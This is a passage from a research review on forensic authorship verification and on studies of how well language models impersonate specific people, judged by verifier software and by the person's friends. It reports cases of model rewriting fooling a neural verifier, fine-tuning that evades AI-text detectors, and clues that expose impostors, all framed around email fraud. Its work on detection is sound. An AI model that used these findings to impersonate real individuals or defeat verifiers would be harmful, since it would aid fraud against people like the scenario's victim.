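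Calibration is the usual remedy, and Barlow and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts. If it rains on only 60% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance, the forecasts are too high, and past records show by how much to lower them. An analyst corrects the software's scores in the same way, using pairs of texts whose authorship is known, usually by fitting a formula that shifts and rescales the scores.

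Forensic scientists measure the quality of likelihood ratios with an error score that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that always answers "the evidence is neutral". Confident mistakes raise the score most. On the Enron emails, Nini and colleagues found that calibration reduced LambdaG's score from 3.63, much worse than always answering "neutral", to 0.43. But calibration requires suitable pairs of texts, ideally of the same kind and length as those in the case, and the other side's expert can dispute the choice of any pair.

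Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid using the extra pairs. Their better correction multiplies the raw score by the proportion of items that appear only once in the masked disputed text, so repetitive texts count for less. It did at least as well as ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests, and in many of the others it was only slightly worse.

An impersonator can raise the score by repeating one of the target's habits. In the invented example, each sentence that starts with "so" multiplies the ratio by 5. A fraudster who noticed this habit and started ten sentences this way would raise the ratio almost ten millionfold. Barlow and colleagues make the same point about Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife and whose overuse of semicolons could have raised the score for her as the author. Their correction should reduce this effect, but they tested it only on ordinary writing.

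### Learned style embeddings

The methods described so far count features that a person chose. Another approach uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text. These numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where two texts with similar style should end up close together.

In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021), Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained such a network, called LUAR, on comments by a million Reddit users. At each step they gave it two collections of writing from each of 128 people. They adjusted the network so that each person's two collections moved closer together on the map and farther from other people's. They did not specify which features it should use. The finished network turns any text into 512 numbers.

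*Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023) describes STAR, which follows the same principle. Its training data consisted of 4.5 million texts by about 70,000 authors, taken from Twitter, Reddit, blogs and old books.

An analyst verifies a text by measuring its distance from the known writing. Gupta and Ishihara measured these distances for Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, each review about 700 words long. In LUAR's space, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A cutoff of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, so a pair 0.22 apart would be judged to share an author.

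The performance score is the chance that a random same-author pair is closer together than a random different-author pair. LUAR scored 0.96 and STAR 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. These are good results, but the reviews were unusually uniform in length and kind. The distance between two texts also has to be calibrated to a likelihood ratio before it can serve as evidence.

Embeddings are also hard to interpret because none of the 512 numbers corresponds to a specific feature, such as comma use. This makes it hard to tell whether the network has learned style or subject matter. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that separating the two completely may be impossible.

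### Accuracy on ordinary writing

In the most useful comparison, Nini and colleagues assembled twelve collections of human writing and made equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs from each, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for seven of the collections, with lengths in tokens. LambdaG and the impostors method used masked text, while LUAR used the original wording and had some further training.

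| Collection | Average length, known / disputed | LambdaG | Impostors | LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 592 / 754 | 96 | 92 | 95 |
| Enron emails | 763 / 882 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Blogs | 740 / 882 | 89 | 83 | 90 |
| Forum posts, author changes topic | 2,306 / 2,114 | 87 | 69 | 61 |
| Academic papers | 1,479 / 2,492 | 78 | 78 | 70 |
| Restaurant and hotel reviews | 139 / 167 | 77 | 65 | 75 |
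| News articles | 680 / 942 | 71 | 68 | 81 |

LambdaG came first in seven of the twelve collections and second in four. The Enron figure rests on only 96 pairs, so it could easily be six points too high or too low. LambdaG accepted 42 of the 48 same-author pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 48 different-author pairs. An acceptance is therefore 14 times as likely when the author is the same. At prior odds of 1 to 4, an acceptance raises the probability that the manager wrote a disputed text from 20% to 78%.

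A change of topic can lower a program's accuracy. For their forum test, Nini and colleagues drew each same-author pair from two communities, one about statistics and one about academic life, and each different-author pair from a single community. A program that relied on subject matter would tend to get the answers backwards. LUAR, which had scored 90% on blogs, scored 61% on the forum posts.

The results on the news articles are harder to interpret. LUAR did best there, but its accuracy fell from 81% to 58% when the researchers masked the articles. It may have been recognizing reporters by the subjects they cover. However, LUAR was trained on unmasked text, so masking also puts it at a disadvantage.

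Masking usually helps LambdaG. In all twelve collections it did better with masking than without, by between half a percentage point and eight points.

More text helps within one kind of writing, but longer kinds of writing are not always easier to judge. The academic papers are among the longest texts and gave poor results, probably because formal prose leaves little room for individual habits and because each author's two papers were on average almost 16 years apart. Chat logs, which are short and full of nonstandard spelling, were the easiest. For blog posts, *PersonalBench* (2026) reports that LUAR scored 0.76 on the measure that Gupta and Ishihara used when it compared single posts, and 0.96 when it had five posts on each side.

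Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on text-message samples of 100 to 500 tokens. With 100 tokens of known writing, the results were close to useless under every kind of correction. They became reasonably good from about 200 tokens each of known and disputed writing. Each sample was made by joining many messages, just as each Enron "text" in the table combines several emails. A single twenty-word request for money is much shorter than any sample in these tests. Software might provide useful evidence about the month of disputed emails, but probably not about the one Jo received.

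A change of genre often reduces accuracy more than a change of topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained versions of LUAR on Amazon reviews and on fan fiction, and measured how often the right author appeared in each version's top eight guesses. For the Amazon version, the rate was 83% on other Amazon reviews but only 24% on Reddit comments. The Reddit version did better on other genres, with 69% on Amazon reviews and 42% on fan fiction, which they attribute to the size and wider range of topics of its training data.

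LambdaG's accuracy depends on the genre of its comparison population, though less than the impostors method's does. When Nini and colleagues judged chat logs against a population of academic papers, accuracy fell by about 27 points but stayed above chance. Using one kind of review to judge another reduced accuracy only slightly.

In most of these tests, though, the known and disputed texts were of the same genre. Wang's evidence from students suggests that accuracy would fall further if the genres differed, as they often do in real cases.

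### Imitators and machine-written text

In the accuracy tests, the texts by other authors always came from people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. An impersonator has studied the target, so a method's success at rejecting strangers' texts is weak evidence that it can reject imitations.

Suppose the site manager starts half his emails with "Morning" and no comma, and 2% of other people do. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.02, or 25 in his favor. If the alternative author is instead a fraudster who has read his emails and copies the greeting 40% of the time, the ratio drops to 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25, and the greeting is almost no evidence that he wrote the email. The possibility that someone else wrote it has to include people trying to sound like him, and a comparison population of honest colleagues leaves them out. LambdaG relies on grammatical habits, which helps only to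 the extent that imitators fail to copy them.

A verifier could reject a model's imitation more easily than a human stranger's writing if the model's prose has habits of its own, because it may react to those habits rather than to the absence of the manager's. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR do this, because both rejected a model's imitations more often than they rejected the wrong human authors. Their figures also imply that LUAR rejected fewer than six in ten of the wrong human authors in the Enron emails, so the baseline for that comparison was low.

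Authorship verification differs from AI-text detection, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, regardless of its supposed author. If the site manager has a model tidy up an email and then sends it himself, a detector may correctly label it machine-written, although nobody has impersonated anyone. The detector may also miss a fraud because it correctly labels a human fraudster's email as human-written. A verifier could reject the manager's own tidied email because little of its wording is his. Forensic linguists at the University of Manchester list authorship analysis and questions about AI use as separate services.

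Style features learned from human authors also help to separate human from machine text, according to *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026). Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave two systems a 500-word passage and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a model, and had them pick the original author's. When GPT-4o wrote the machine continuation, a style embedding chose correctly 82% of the time and GPT-4o, acting as judge, 68%. The embedding was right about every podcast transcript but only 55% of academic texts. The judge did best on fiction, at 96%.

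In that experiment, the correct text was always by the same author and was also the only one written by a human, so a system could find it by recognizing either the author's style or human writing in general. An investigator who wants to know whether the site manager wrote an email cannot rely on recognizing human writing, because another person may have written it.

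## Software tests of how well models imitate individuals

Researchers can grade imitations with authorship verification software instead of human judges. They give a model samples of a person's writing, have it write something new in the same style, and use the software to compare the result with the person's real texts. The imitation succeeds if the software classifies all the texts as the work of one person. Success rates range from near zero in some studies to near 100% in others.

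Gupta and Ishihara tested the newest models, in December 2025 and January 2026. From their 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they kept the 100 whose reviews were most alike. For each reviewer, six models each read three of the person's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product the samples didn't cover. The researchers repeated this with three other reviews by the same person and used both a bare request and a more detailed one, for a total of 400 imitations per model. An imitation counted as a success if its distance from the samples in LUAR's space was below their cutoff of 0.2648.

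Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. The researchers left out Perplexity, which kept refusing the task. Claude's imitations were an average distance of 0.38 from the samples, and those of the four models ranked below it averaged more than 0.43. The average distance between real reviews by different people was 0.37. By this measure, most imitations were less like the target's writing than a stranger's review would have been.

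Even Gemini's 32.5% is probably too high. The cutoff was based on all 2,144 reviewers, but the chosen 100 were much more consistent than the full group, and the six reviews used for each of them averaged only 0.13 apart. An analyst who knew how consistent one of these people was could set a stricter cutoff, which would probably reject some of the imitations that passed.

### Copying and imitation

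Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the bare request, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sample sentence. The detailed request included an instruction not to copy, but Gemini still copied 690. Some were stock phrases such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Elsewhere it kept most of a sentence and changed the product, turning a remark about how hard it is to convince Fitbit into one about "the developers". GPT 5.2 copied two sentences with one request and three with the other.

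People also repeat themselves. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each person's first three reviews with the other three, they found 58 identical sentences across the 100 people. The Enron lawyer Gerald Nemec wrote "please review and let's discuss" 23 times, and an imitation that left the phrase out would not sound like him. On a score for shared phrases that runs from 0 to 1, the reviewers averaged 0.33 with themselves, and a faithful imitator would score close to that. Gemini scored above 0.9, far too high. The other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.29, even when nobody had told them not to copy, and mostly failed to pick up the phrases that these people habitually reuse.

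Copying has limited value for fraud. Jo's impostor most needs a sentence about the roofing supplier's new bank account, and none of the site manager's old emails contains one. Surrounding it with copied sentences could bring the whole email closer to his style, but an investigator who has the old emails can find the copied text by searching for it. The distance score alone would not reveal the copying, so Gupta and Ishihara argue that anyone who measures imitation this way should also check for reused text.

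### Easier and harder targets

For five of the six models, the more alike a person's writing samples were, the closer the imitations came. The rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one, was 0.66 for Gemini and between about 0.37 and 0.51 for the other four. For DeepSeek, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

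Part of this result comes from how average distance is calculated. An imitation is closer on average to samples that are close together than to samples scattered around the same center, so a consistent writer gets a lower distance even if the model imitates that person no better. This effect should be small here because all 100 reviewers were unusually consistent. Choosing such consistent reviewers matters more for interpreting the success rates. Yadav and colleagues needed more than one style to describe most of the writers they modeled, and such people would probably be harder to imitate than these reviewers.

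### Why forensic methods reject most imitations

A fraudster is more likely to fake an email than a product review. Zeng and Nini worked with emails, text messages and tweets. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite someone else's text so that it appeared to come from the target. They used the same source text for every target in a collection, so differences between targets reflect the imitation rather than the topic. But the results for each collection depend on a single source text, which may have been unusual.

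The researchers tried four approaches to imitation, ranging from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best. They then ran each imitation through six verifiers (n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LambdaG, and the neural networks LUAR, STAR and AdHominem) and calibrated all the scores to likelihood ratios.

The great majority of the ratios favored a different author, and the elaborate approaches did no better than the one-sentence request. AdHominem was less decisive, with many ratios close to neutral. Rejections were most confident for tweets and least confident for emails.

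Some verifiers rejected imitations more readily than genuine texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for real emails by the wrong author, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. This is odd, because an imitation ought to be at least a little more like the target's writing than a stranger's email is.

Zeng and Nini trace part of this to repetition. People reuse words and phrases, while GPT-4o varied its wording more than the people it imitated. They measured this partly by dividing the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. Suppose the site manager writes "So can you pay it today, so we can get the roof on". That is 13 words, with "so" and "can" each appearing twice, so the ratio is 11/13, or 0.85. If a model instead writes "So could you settle it today, which lets us get the roof on", all 13 words are different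 and the ratio is 1. The researchers also measured how much each text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more, and its entropy, which is higher when a writer has fewer favorite words. The imitations were more varied than the targets' own writing on all three measures in all three collections.

This explanation suits n-gram tracing well. If the manager always writes "let me know when", the phrase will turn up in his old emails and in a genuine new one, whereas a model that keeps varying its wording leaves fewer matches. The explanation is closer to a guess for LUAR and STAR, because their numbers don't correspond to particular habits. Zeng and Nini also did not test whether changing the diversity of the imitations changed the verdicts.

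By contrast, LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less often than strangers' texts, as we would expect if GPT-4o picked up a few of the target's habits.

### High scores and lenient judges

Other researchers report that imitations succeed far more often. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 400 ordinary writers: 150 Enron employees, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. They gave each model five texts by one of these people and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write up the summary in that person's style. A verifier then compared the result with the real sixth text.

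They also ran four of the models with the summary but no samples. The table gives the percentage of texts that the verifier attributed to the right person, with the range across models.

| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94 | 95–97 |
| Enron emails | 85–86 | 96–97 |
| Reddit posts | 49–57 | 50–66 |
| Blog posts | 8–10 | 17–21 |

The acceptance rate for emails overstates how well the models imitated style. The verifier accepted 85% of the emails written by models that had seen none of the target's writing (middle column), so it cannot have been recognizing the target's style. The summary told the model what the email was about, and the verifier, which saw the unmasked text, apparently counted the matching subject as evidence of authorship. Giving the models samples of the target's writing raised the acceptance rate by about eleven points, which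 is a better estimate of the effect of imitation. For news articles, the samples added only about two to three and a half points, probably because journalists tend to cover their own subjects.

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report the highest scores of all. Five openly available models wrote in the style of academic essays. When a model was given only a statistical profile of the writer, such as punctuation rates and common word pairs, the verifier accepted 3% to 7% of its essays. The rate rose to 68% to 95% with one paragraph of the person's writing, and 91% to 100% with two. Models given the first half of an essay to continue passed at least 97% of the time.

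Jemama and Kumar's verifier used the first and last 500 words of a single essay as its examples of texts by the same author, and passages from different essays as its examples of texts by different authors. Two ends of an essay share a subject as well as an author, so the verifier would tend to treat a shared subject as a sign of a shared author. When the researchers gave a model one sample paragraph, they told it to write about something else, but if the model drifted back toward the original subject, the verifier would probably have accepted the result. The verifier also did worse on a second collection of essays. They report 94.5% accuracy there, but their counts work out to 85%.

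The results in *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) are harder to dismiss. The researchers used fan fiction to attack BigBird, a neural verifier that had outperformed several others. For each of five prolific authors, they took about 500 pairs of stories, each with one story by that author and one by somebody else. A small open model extracted the author's style from a few stories and rewrote the other person's story to match it. An attack succeeded if the verifier had correctly told the two authors apart before the rewrite but judged them to be the same person afterward.

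The rewriting succeeded 35% to 75% of the time, depending on the author, and about 50% on average. A larger model from the same family averaged 55%. The 78% in the paper's abstract is the maximum.

Subject matter can't easily explain these successes, because the rewriting was supposed to preserve each story's content, and the verifier had classified the same pairs as being by different authors beforehand. Machine rewriting also doesn't always make a "same author" result more likely. When the team paraphrased stories to hide who wrote them, the verifier wrongly attributed as many as 83% of genuine same-author pairs to different authors. So the models seem to have moved the stories toward particular authors' writing, at least as this verifier measures style.

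The figure may still be unreliable, because the test covered only five authors and the verifier had trained on other stories by the same people. The rewriting also damaged the content. In one example, a plain third-person sentence about a character being knocked down by someone's wings became a first-person outburst beginning "Holy crap". Such changes do little harm in fan fiction, but a fraudulent email has to keep the amount, account and deadline intact.

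### What accounts for the disagreement

| Study | What the model saw | What judged the result | Accepted as the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Ishihara | Three product reviews | LUAR with a fixed cutoff | 0–32.5% |
| Zeng and Nini | Emails, texts or tweets | Six verifiers, calibrated | Few |
| Wang and colleagues | Five texts and a summary | Verifier that also responds to subject | 17–21% (blogs) to 95–97% (news) |
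| Alperin and colleagues | Four to eight stories | One neural verifier | 35–75% |
| Jemama and Kumar | Two paragraphs | Verifier calibrated on halves of essays | 91–100% |

The choice of verification method explains much of the spread in scores. Verifiers that respond to subject matter give the highest scores, and the methods forensic linguists use accept the fewest imitations. The test without samples that Wang and colleagues ran is a good way to detect a lenient verifier. If a verifier accepts text from a model with no information about the person's writing, its acceptance of an imitation is very little evidence that the imitation is good.

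Two of the studies used very different judges, but both found that genre also matters. Zeng and Nini's verifiers gave their least confident verdicts on emails and their most confident on tweets. Wang and colleagues' verifier accepted nearly all the emails but few blog posts, and their attribution software, which picks an author from a list, put the right person among its top five guesses more often for emails than for blogs or Reddit posts. A model can follow the conventions of workplace email without knowing the writer, but informal writing leaves people more room for their own spelling and jokes, so an imitator has more to get wrong.

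The first few writing samples seem to matter most. Wang and colleagues found that varying the number from two to ten made very little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse. For the Enron emails, the share of texts with the right person among the software's top five guesses fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because emails on one subject show less of how a person writes. For four of their five authors, Alperin and colleagues got better results from three stories than from the author's full set. Jemama and Kumar saw a clear gain from adding a second paragraph, but two paragraphs is still very little text. A fraudster who obtains years of email may therefore not produce a much closer imitation than one who has a handful of messages, although the archive would still supply facts.

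Careful instructions helped little. Zeng and Nini's four approaches produced similar results, and in Gupta and Ishihara's study the detailed request raised Gemini's success rate from 29% to 36% but lowered Grok's from 3% to zero. In a 2024 test of twelve models described by Abbas, researchers also compared simple requests with detailed ones and found the imitations underwhelming overall.

### The wrong author or the wrong species

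A verifier may reject an imitation because it lacks the target's writing habits or because it has the model's own. Abbas summarizes research in which GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people do. In the same research, chat models used present participial clauses, as in "Leaving the site early, he called Jo", two to five times as often as people do. Versions of Llama without chat training wrote more like people.

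Gupta and Ishihara checked whether such habits persist when a model imitates someone else. They trained a classifier on word counts to tell whether a review came from a human or from one of the six models. It was right 87% of the time and recognized more than 95% of the human reviews. Many of its best clues were contractions such as "don't" and "I've". Several of these appear twice in the researchers' list, probably because the classifier counted straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, the classifier identified the models partly by their typography, which has little to do with anyone's style.

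The attribution test by Wang and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. All the candidate authors were human and all the imitations came from models, so a model's own habits would not point to the right candidate. When a model had only the summary of an Enron email, the software included the right person in its top five 27–29% of the time. When the model also had five samples of the person's writing, the figure rose to 56–62%, against about 3% for guessing. For blogs, it rose from 16–20% to 38–44%. The summaries were the same in both conditions, so the gain must come from the samples. Some of it could be vocabulary, since a model can learn a gas trader's words from five emails about gas contracts. Still, models most likely pick up part of a person's style and then obscure it with their own.

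An imitation can fail by missing the person's habits or by showing the model's own. A missing habit will remain useful for detection if models can't learn it from samples. A verifier that relies mainly on the model's own habits will lose its advantage as soon as a model writes more like a human.

Jemama and Kumar found that imitations can match a person's style and still be more predictable than human writing. They measured perplexity, which is how hard it is for a language model to predict a text word by word. The human essays averaged 29.5 and the imitations about 15 to 16, even though their verifier had accepted most of the imitations that were based on samples. About 90% of the machine essays scored below 20, compared with roughly 15% of the human ones. This is compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding that machine text is more varied, because a text can use many different words that are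 each easy to predict in context.

### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning removes much of a model's own style. The clearest evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same assignment and materials, including 20 excerpts from each author's work and a description of the style. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's works.

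Readers saw a real passage by the author and two unlabeled imitations, one by a human and one by a model, and chose the imitation that better captured the author's style. When the model was only prompted, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitation, while 516 college-educated readers had no clear preference. When the model was fine-tuned, the trained writers chose its imitation about 74% of the time and the other readers about 80%.

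The results from AI-text detectors also reversed after fine-tuning. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage for the test, so the 3% is one passage out of thirty, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Clichés explained part of the trained readers' dislike of machine-sounding passages before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward.

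These models did not copy the way Gemini did. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded the real passages that the writers were emulating from the training data and checked that no machine passage repeated the books word for word. On a measure of shared wording where 1 means identical, the machine passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals.

However, the comparison was with other imitators, so it shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Rushdie better than a talented young writer can, but not whether its writing could pass for his. No one ran the passages through an authorship verifier, and the readers had never met the authors.

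It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary people. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, and authors with more published work did not get better imitations. But the prices that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that even the smallest collection contained roughly 900,000 tokens, while a few hundred work emails might come to 40,000. The finding that the amount of text doesn't matter applies to authors with several books, and may not hold for someone with one-twentieth as much text as the smallest collection.

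There is little evidence for private individuals. Alperin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each of five fan-fiction authors. Success rates ranged from 11% to 77%, and for four of the five authors, a newer model did better by rewriting the stories without fine-tuning. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a fine-tuned current model could do. Shi and colleagues got good results from 500 of a person's chat messages, but the judges were people who knew the target, not software.

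Zeng and Nini left fine-tuning for future research, so their reassuring results apply only to prompting. LUAR and STAR seem most vulnerable to fine-tuned imitations, because part of their success may come from recognizing machine prose. LambdaG might do better because it compares grammatical habits directly, but it wrongly accepted a few more imitations than texts by other people even when GPT-4o was only prompted to imitate the author.

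### Conditions that no one has tested

The models in these studies are old by the standards of December 2026. Three of the studies rely on GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested predate GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. No published software test appears to measure how well any of these three newer models imitates an individual's writing.

Better models won't necessarily be better imitators. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did about as well as its smaller and cheaper version, and in Jemama and Kumar's, the smaller of two Qwen models beat the larger one at every number of samples. GPT 5.2 could solve far harder problems than GPT-4o, yet it failed all 400 of its imitation attempts. Developers train these models to write clear, polished prose, which may make them worse at reproducing someone's bad punctuation. But one company's model did more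 than ten times as well as any other in the same experiment as GPT 5.2, though mostly by copying, so a single new release could do much better than earlier models. The success rates of January's models are therefore a poor guide to those of today's.

Every test also gave the model samples of the same kind of writing that it had to produce. A fraudster who has only the site manager's work emails and wants to impersonate him in texts to his daughter has a harder task. *Synthetic idiolectal styles in authorship analysis* (Kredens and Blake, 2025) describes an experiment for this situation, in which 112 people had each written seven kinds of text and models had to reproduce each person's style in an eighth. The conference abstract gives no results.

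These studies also did not test short messages. Their shortest texts were about 250 tokens long, several times the length of the email Jo received and far longer than a text message asking for money.

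## Experiments with readers who know the person

Jo judges the site manager's emails without a verifier. She has read his emails for years, knows roughly what he would ask her to do, and may spend ten seconds on each message. Since 2025, three teams have tested whether people who know someone can tell when a model is writing as that person. Other researchers have run similar tests on readers who knew the target only from books, television or company messages.

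### Three-minute chats with an acquaintance

In the largest of these experiments, Shi and colleagues had 114 people chat by text, each time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. Twelve people supplied their message histories for the imitations. Each chat lasted three minutes and started from a set topic, such as whether cereal is a soup. The researchers matched the models' typing speed to the real person's and added random pauses. After each chat, the participant said whether the other writer was the acquaintance or an AI.

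| Who was writing | Chats | Participants said it was the real person |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 71% |
| Small model fine-tuned on the full message history, with searchable memory | 108 | 44% |
| The same model without the memory | 93 | 42% |
| Small model fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35% |
| Small model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with samples, with memory | 96 | 25% |
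| o1, prompted with samples, with memory | 90 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with samples, with memory | 93 | 5% |

Participants knew that a machine might be writing, and they took the real person for an AI in 29% of chats. They accepted the real person only 1.6 times as often as the best imitation, so their verdicts are weak evidence. If the writer is equally likely to be either beforehand, an acceptance raises the probability that the writer is real from 50% to 61%, and a rejection lowers it to 35%.

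The best fine-tuned model passed in 48 of 108 chats and the best prompted one in 24 of 96, a gap too large to attribute to luck. The two-point gain in the pass rate with the memory could easily be luck, since each figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. More training data seems to have helped, as the pass rate rose from 25% with the smallest amount to 44% with the largest. But in the software tests, giving a prompted model more samples made little difference. A long message history may therefore be more useful for training a model than for supplying samples to put in a prompt.

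GPT-4o's imitations mostly failed the forensic software in Zeng and Nini's tests, and they also did worst with readers who knew the person. The small model that did best is openly available, and its training cost less than $5 in computing.

### Friends and strangers disagree

A model can pass as human without passing as a specific person. In an ordinary Turing test, judges only have to tell a human from a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human in 73% of games.

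In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well friends and strangers could recognize the writing of one volunteer, who contributed about ten years of private messages. The volunteer and five systems built on the same small model answered 60 questions, half of them small talk ("What news did you see recently?") and half about the volunteer's opinions. Judges then ranked the six answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who received a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

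The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred to the real answers an imitation by a system that had a memory of the volunteer's messages but no fine-tuning. Systems of that kind did worst among the friends.

The answers to one question suggest why. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big cities and gave a reason. The system without fine-tuning also leaned toward big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A friend may know that the volunteer doesn't talk like that, while a stranger has no reason to find such a balanced answer odd.

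The friends preferred the real answers to the best imitation (p = 0.006). If they had been guessing, a preference at least that strong would turn up about six times in a thousand. The result is less certain than this suggests, because the test treats every ranking as separate evidence, although all the rankings came from seven people judging one volunteer. Someone with blander habits might have been easier to imitate.

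Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the strongest system could use. Its wording became more like the volunteer's as the history grew to about eight years, then slightly less so with older messages included. They measured this by counting shared words, not by asking the friends, so the result is only weak evidence that very old messages are a poor guide to how someone writes now.

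### A model against the person's own friends

A fraudster without a model would have to do the imitation personally, so it would help to know whether a person or a model does it better. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with their Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator has to tell a friend from an impostor. All three spend up to ten minutes planning how to handle a made-up emergency, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper.

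The team first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other. Then they built a system on Gemini 1.5 Pro that used one researcher's message archive to impersonate him, and recruited 20 of his friends and colleagues. In ten rounds, a friend chose between the system and a second friend, both pretending to be the researcher, who wasn't in the chat. In another twenty rounds, a friend chose between the system and the researcher himself. The team didn't tell these participants that an AI was involved until the end.

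| Choice facing the interrogator | Result | 95% interval | How often coin flips would be at least this lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend or someone imitating that friend, all human | Right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%) | 39–73% | 58% |
| The model or a friend, both imitating the researcher | Chose the model in 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% | 34% |
| The researcher or the model imitating him | Chose the researcher in 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% | 26% |

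None of these results differs reliably from chance. A fair coin flipped ten times splits 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so seven wins in ten are weak evidence that a model imitates a man better than his friends do. The usual standard is a result that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time. To meet it, the interrogators would have needed 21 right out of 30, or 15 out of 20, and the model would have needed to win nine rounds out of ten against the friends.

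The intervals in the table show what the rounds can establish. Take the last row. The friends picked the researcher 65% of the time in twenty rounds, but their true rate, the one that thousands of rounds would reveal, could be higher or lower. For a true rate *p* and *n* rounds, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of what the researchers saw. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, and 1.96 times that is about 22 percentage points. The observed 65% is only 15 points away, so a true rate of 50% stays in. The same calculation for three other rates gives:

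| Possible true rate | 1.96 standard errors | Distance from 65% | Does it fit the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21 points | 25 points | No |
| 50% | 22 points | 15 points | Yes |
| 80% | 18 points | 15 points | Yes |
| 90% | 13 points | 25 points | No |

The limits on the friends' accuracy are 43% and 82%, so the model's success rate against the researcher is between 18% and 57%. At the low end, his friends would correctly pick him more than four times in five, and at the high end they would choose the model more often than they chose him.

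Twenty rounds are still enough to rule out near-perfect accuracy among the friends. The thirty all-human rounds also rule it out for people judging other people, because a true rate above about 73% fits those results badly. But if the researcher's friends could pick him out 65% of the time, a twenty-round experiment would reach significance at the 5% level only about one time in four. Detecting that rate four times in five would take roughly 90 rounds.

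The design also makes the last row harder to interpret. The researcher had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. But every friend had already read the model's messages in an earlier round, and half had spent that round trying to impersonate him, which may have made the model easier to spot.

### What gave the imitations away

Most groups in the all-human games relied on word choice, small habits such as typos and emoji, and how organized and outgoing the person seemed. They rarely mentioned how fast someone replied, or a person's age, background or opinions.

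The model copied such habits but overdid them. One friend complained of too many emojis. Another noticed that "Yo bruh" had appeared three times in the same format, although the system's instructions told it not to repeat messages. A third knew that the researcher often writes "let's gooooo" toward the end of a conversation, and the model had used it much too early. Jamie Starbuck made a similar mistake when he used too many semicolons in emails he wrote as his dead wife. In both cases the imitator noticed a habit but misjudged how often or when the person used it.

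Other friends judged the player by what it did in the conversation. One called the player incompetent, got no reaction, and reasoned that the researcher would have pushed back. Others noticed that the model summed up everybody's remarks in one long message, or didn't answer a direct question. This fits Grant and MacLeod's suggestion that impersonators are more likely to slip up in handling a conversation than in spelling. The instructions may be partly responsible, though, because they told the model to stay on topic, which could have discouraged it from arguing.

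Shared history also helped. The researcher mentioned New Orleans, where he had been to a bachelor party with one of his friends, and that friend identified him correctly. The model saw the same exchange but did not refer to the trip. In another round it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the friend wondered whether the researcher had ever been to New York. Shi and colleagues similarly found that their models sometimes forced remembered facts into chats where they didn't belong.

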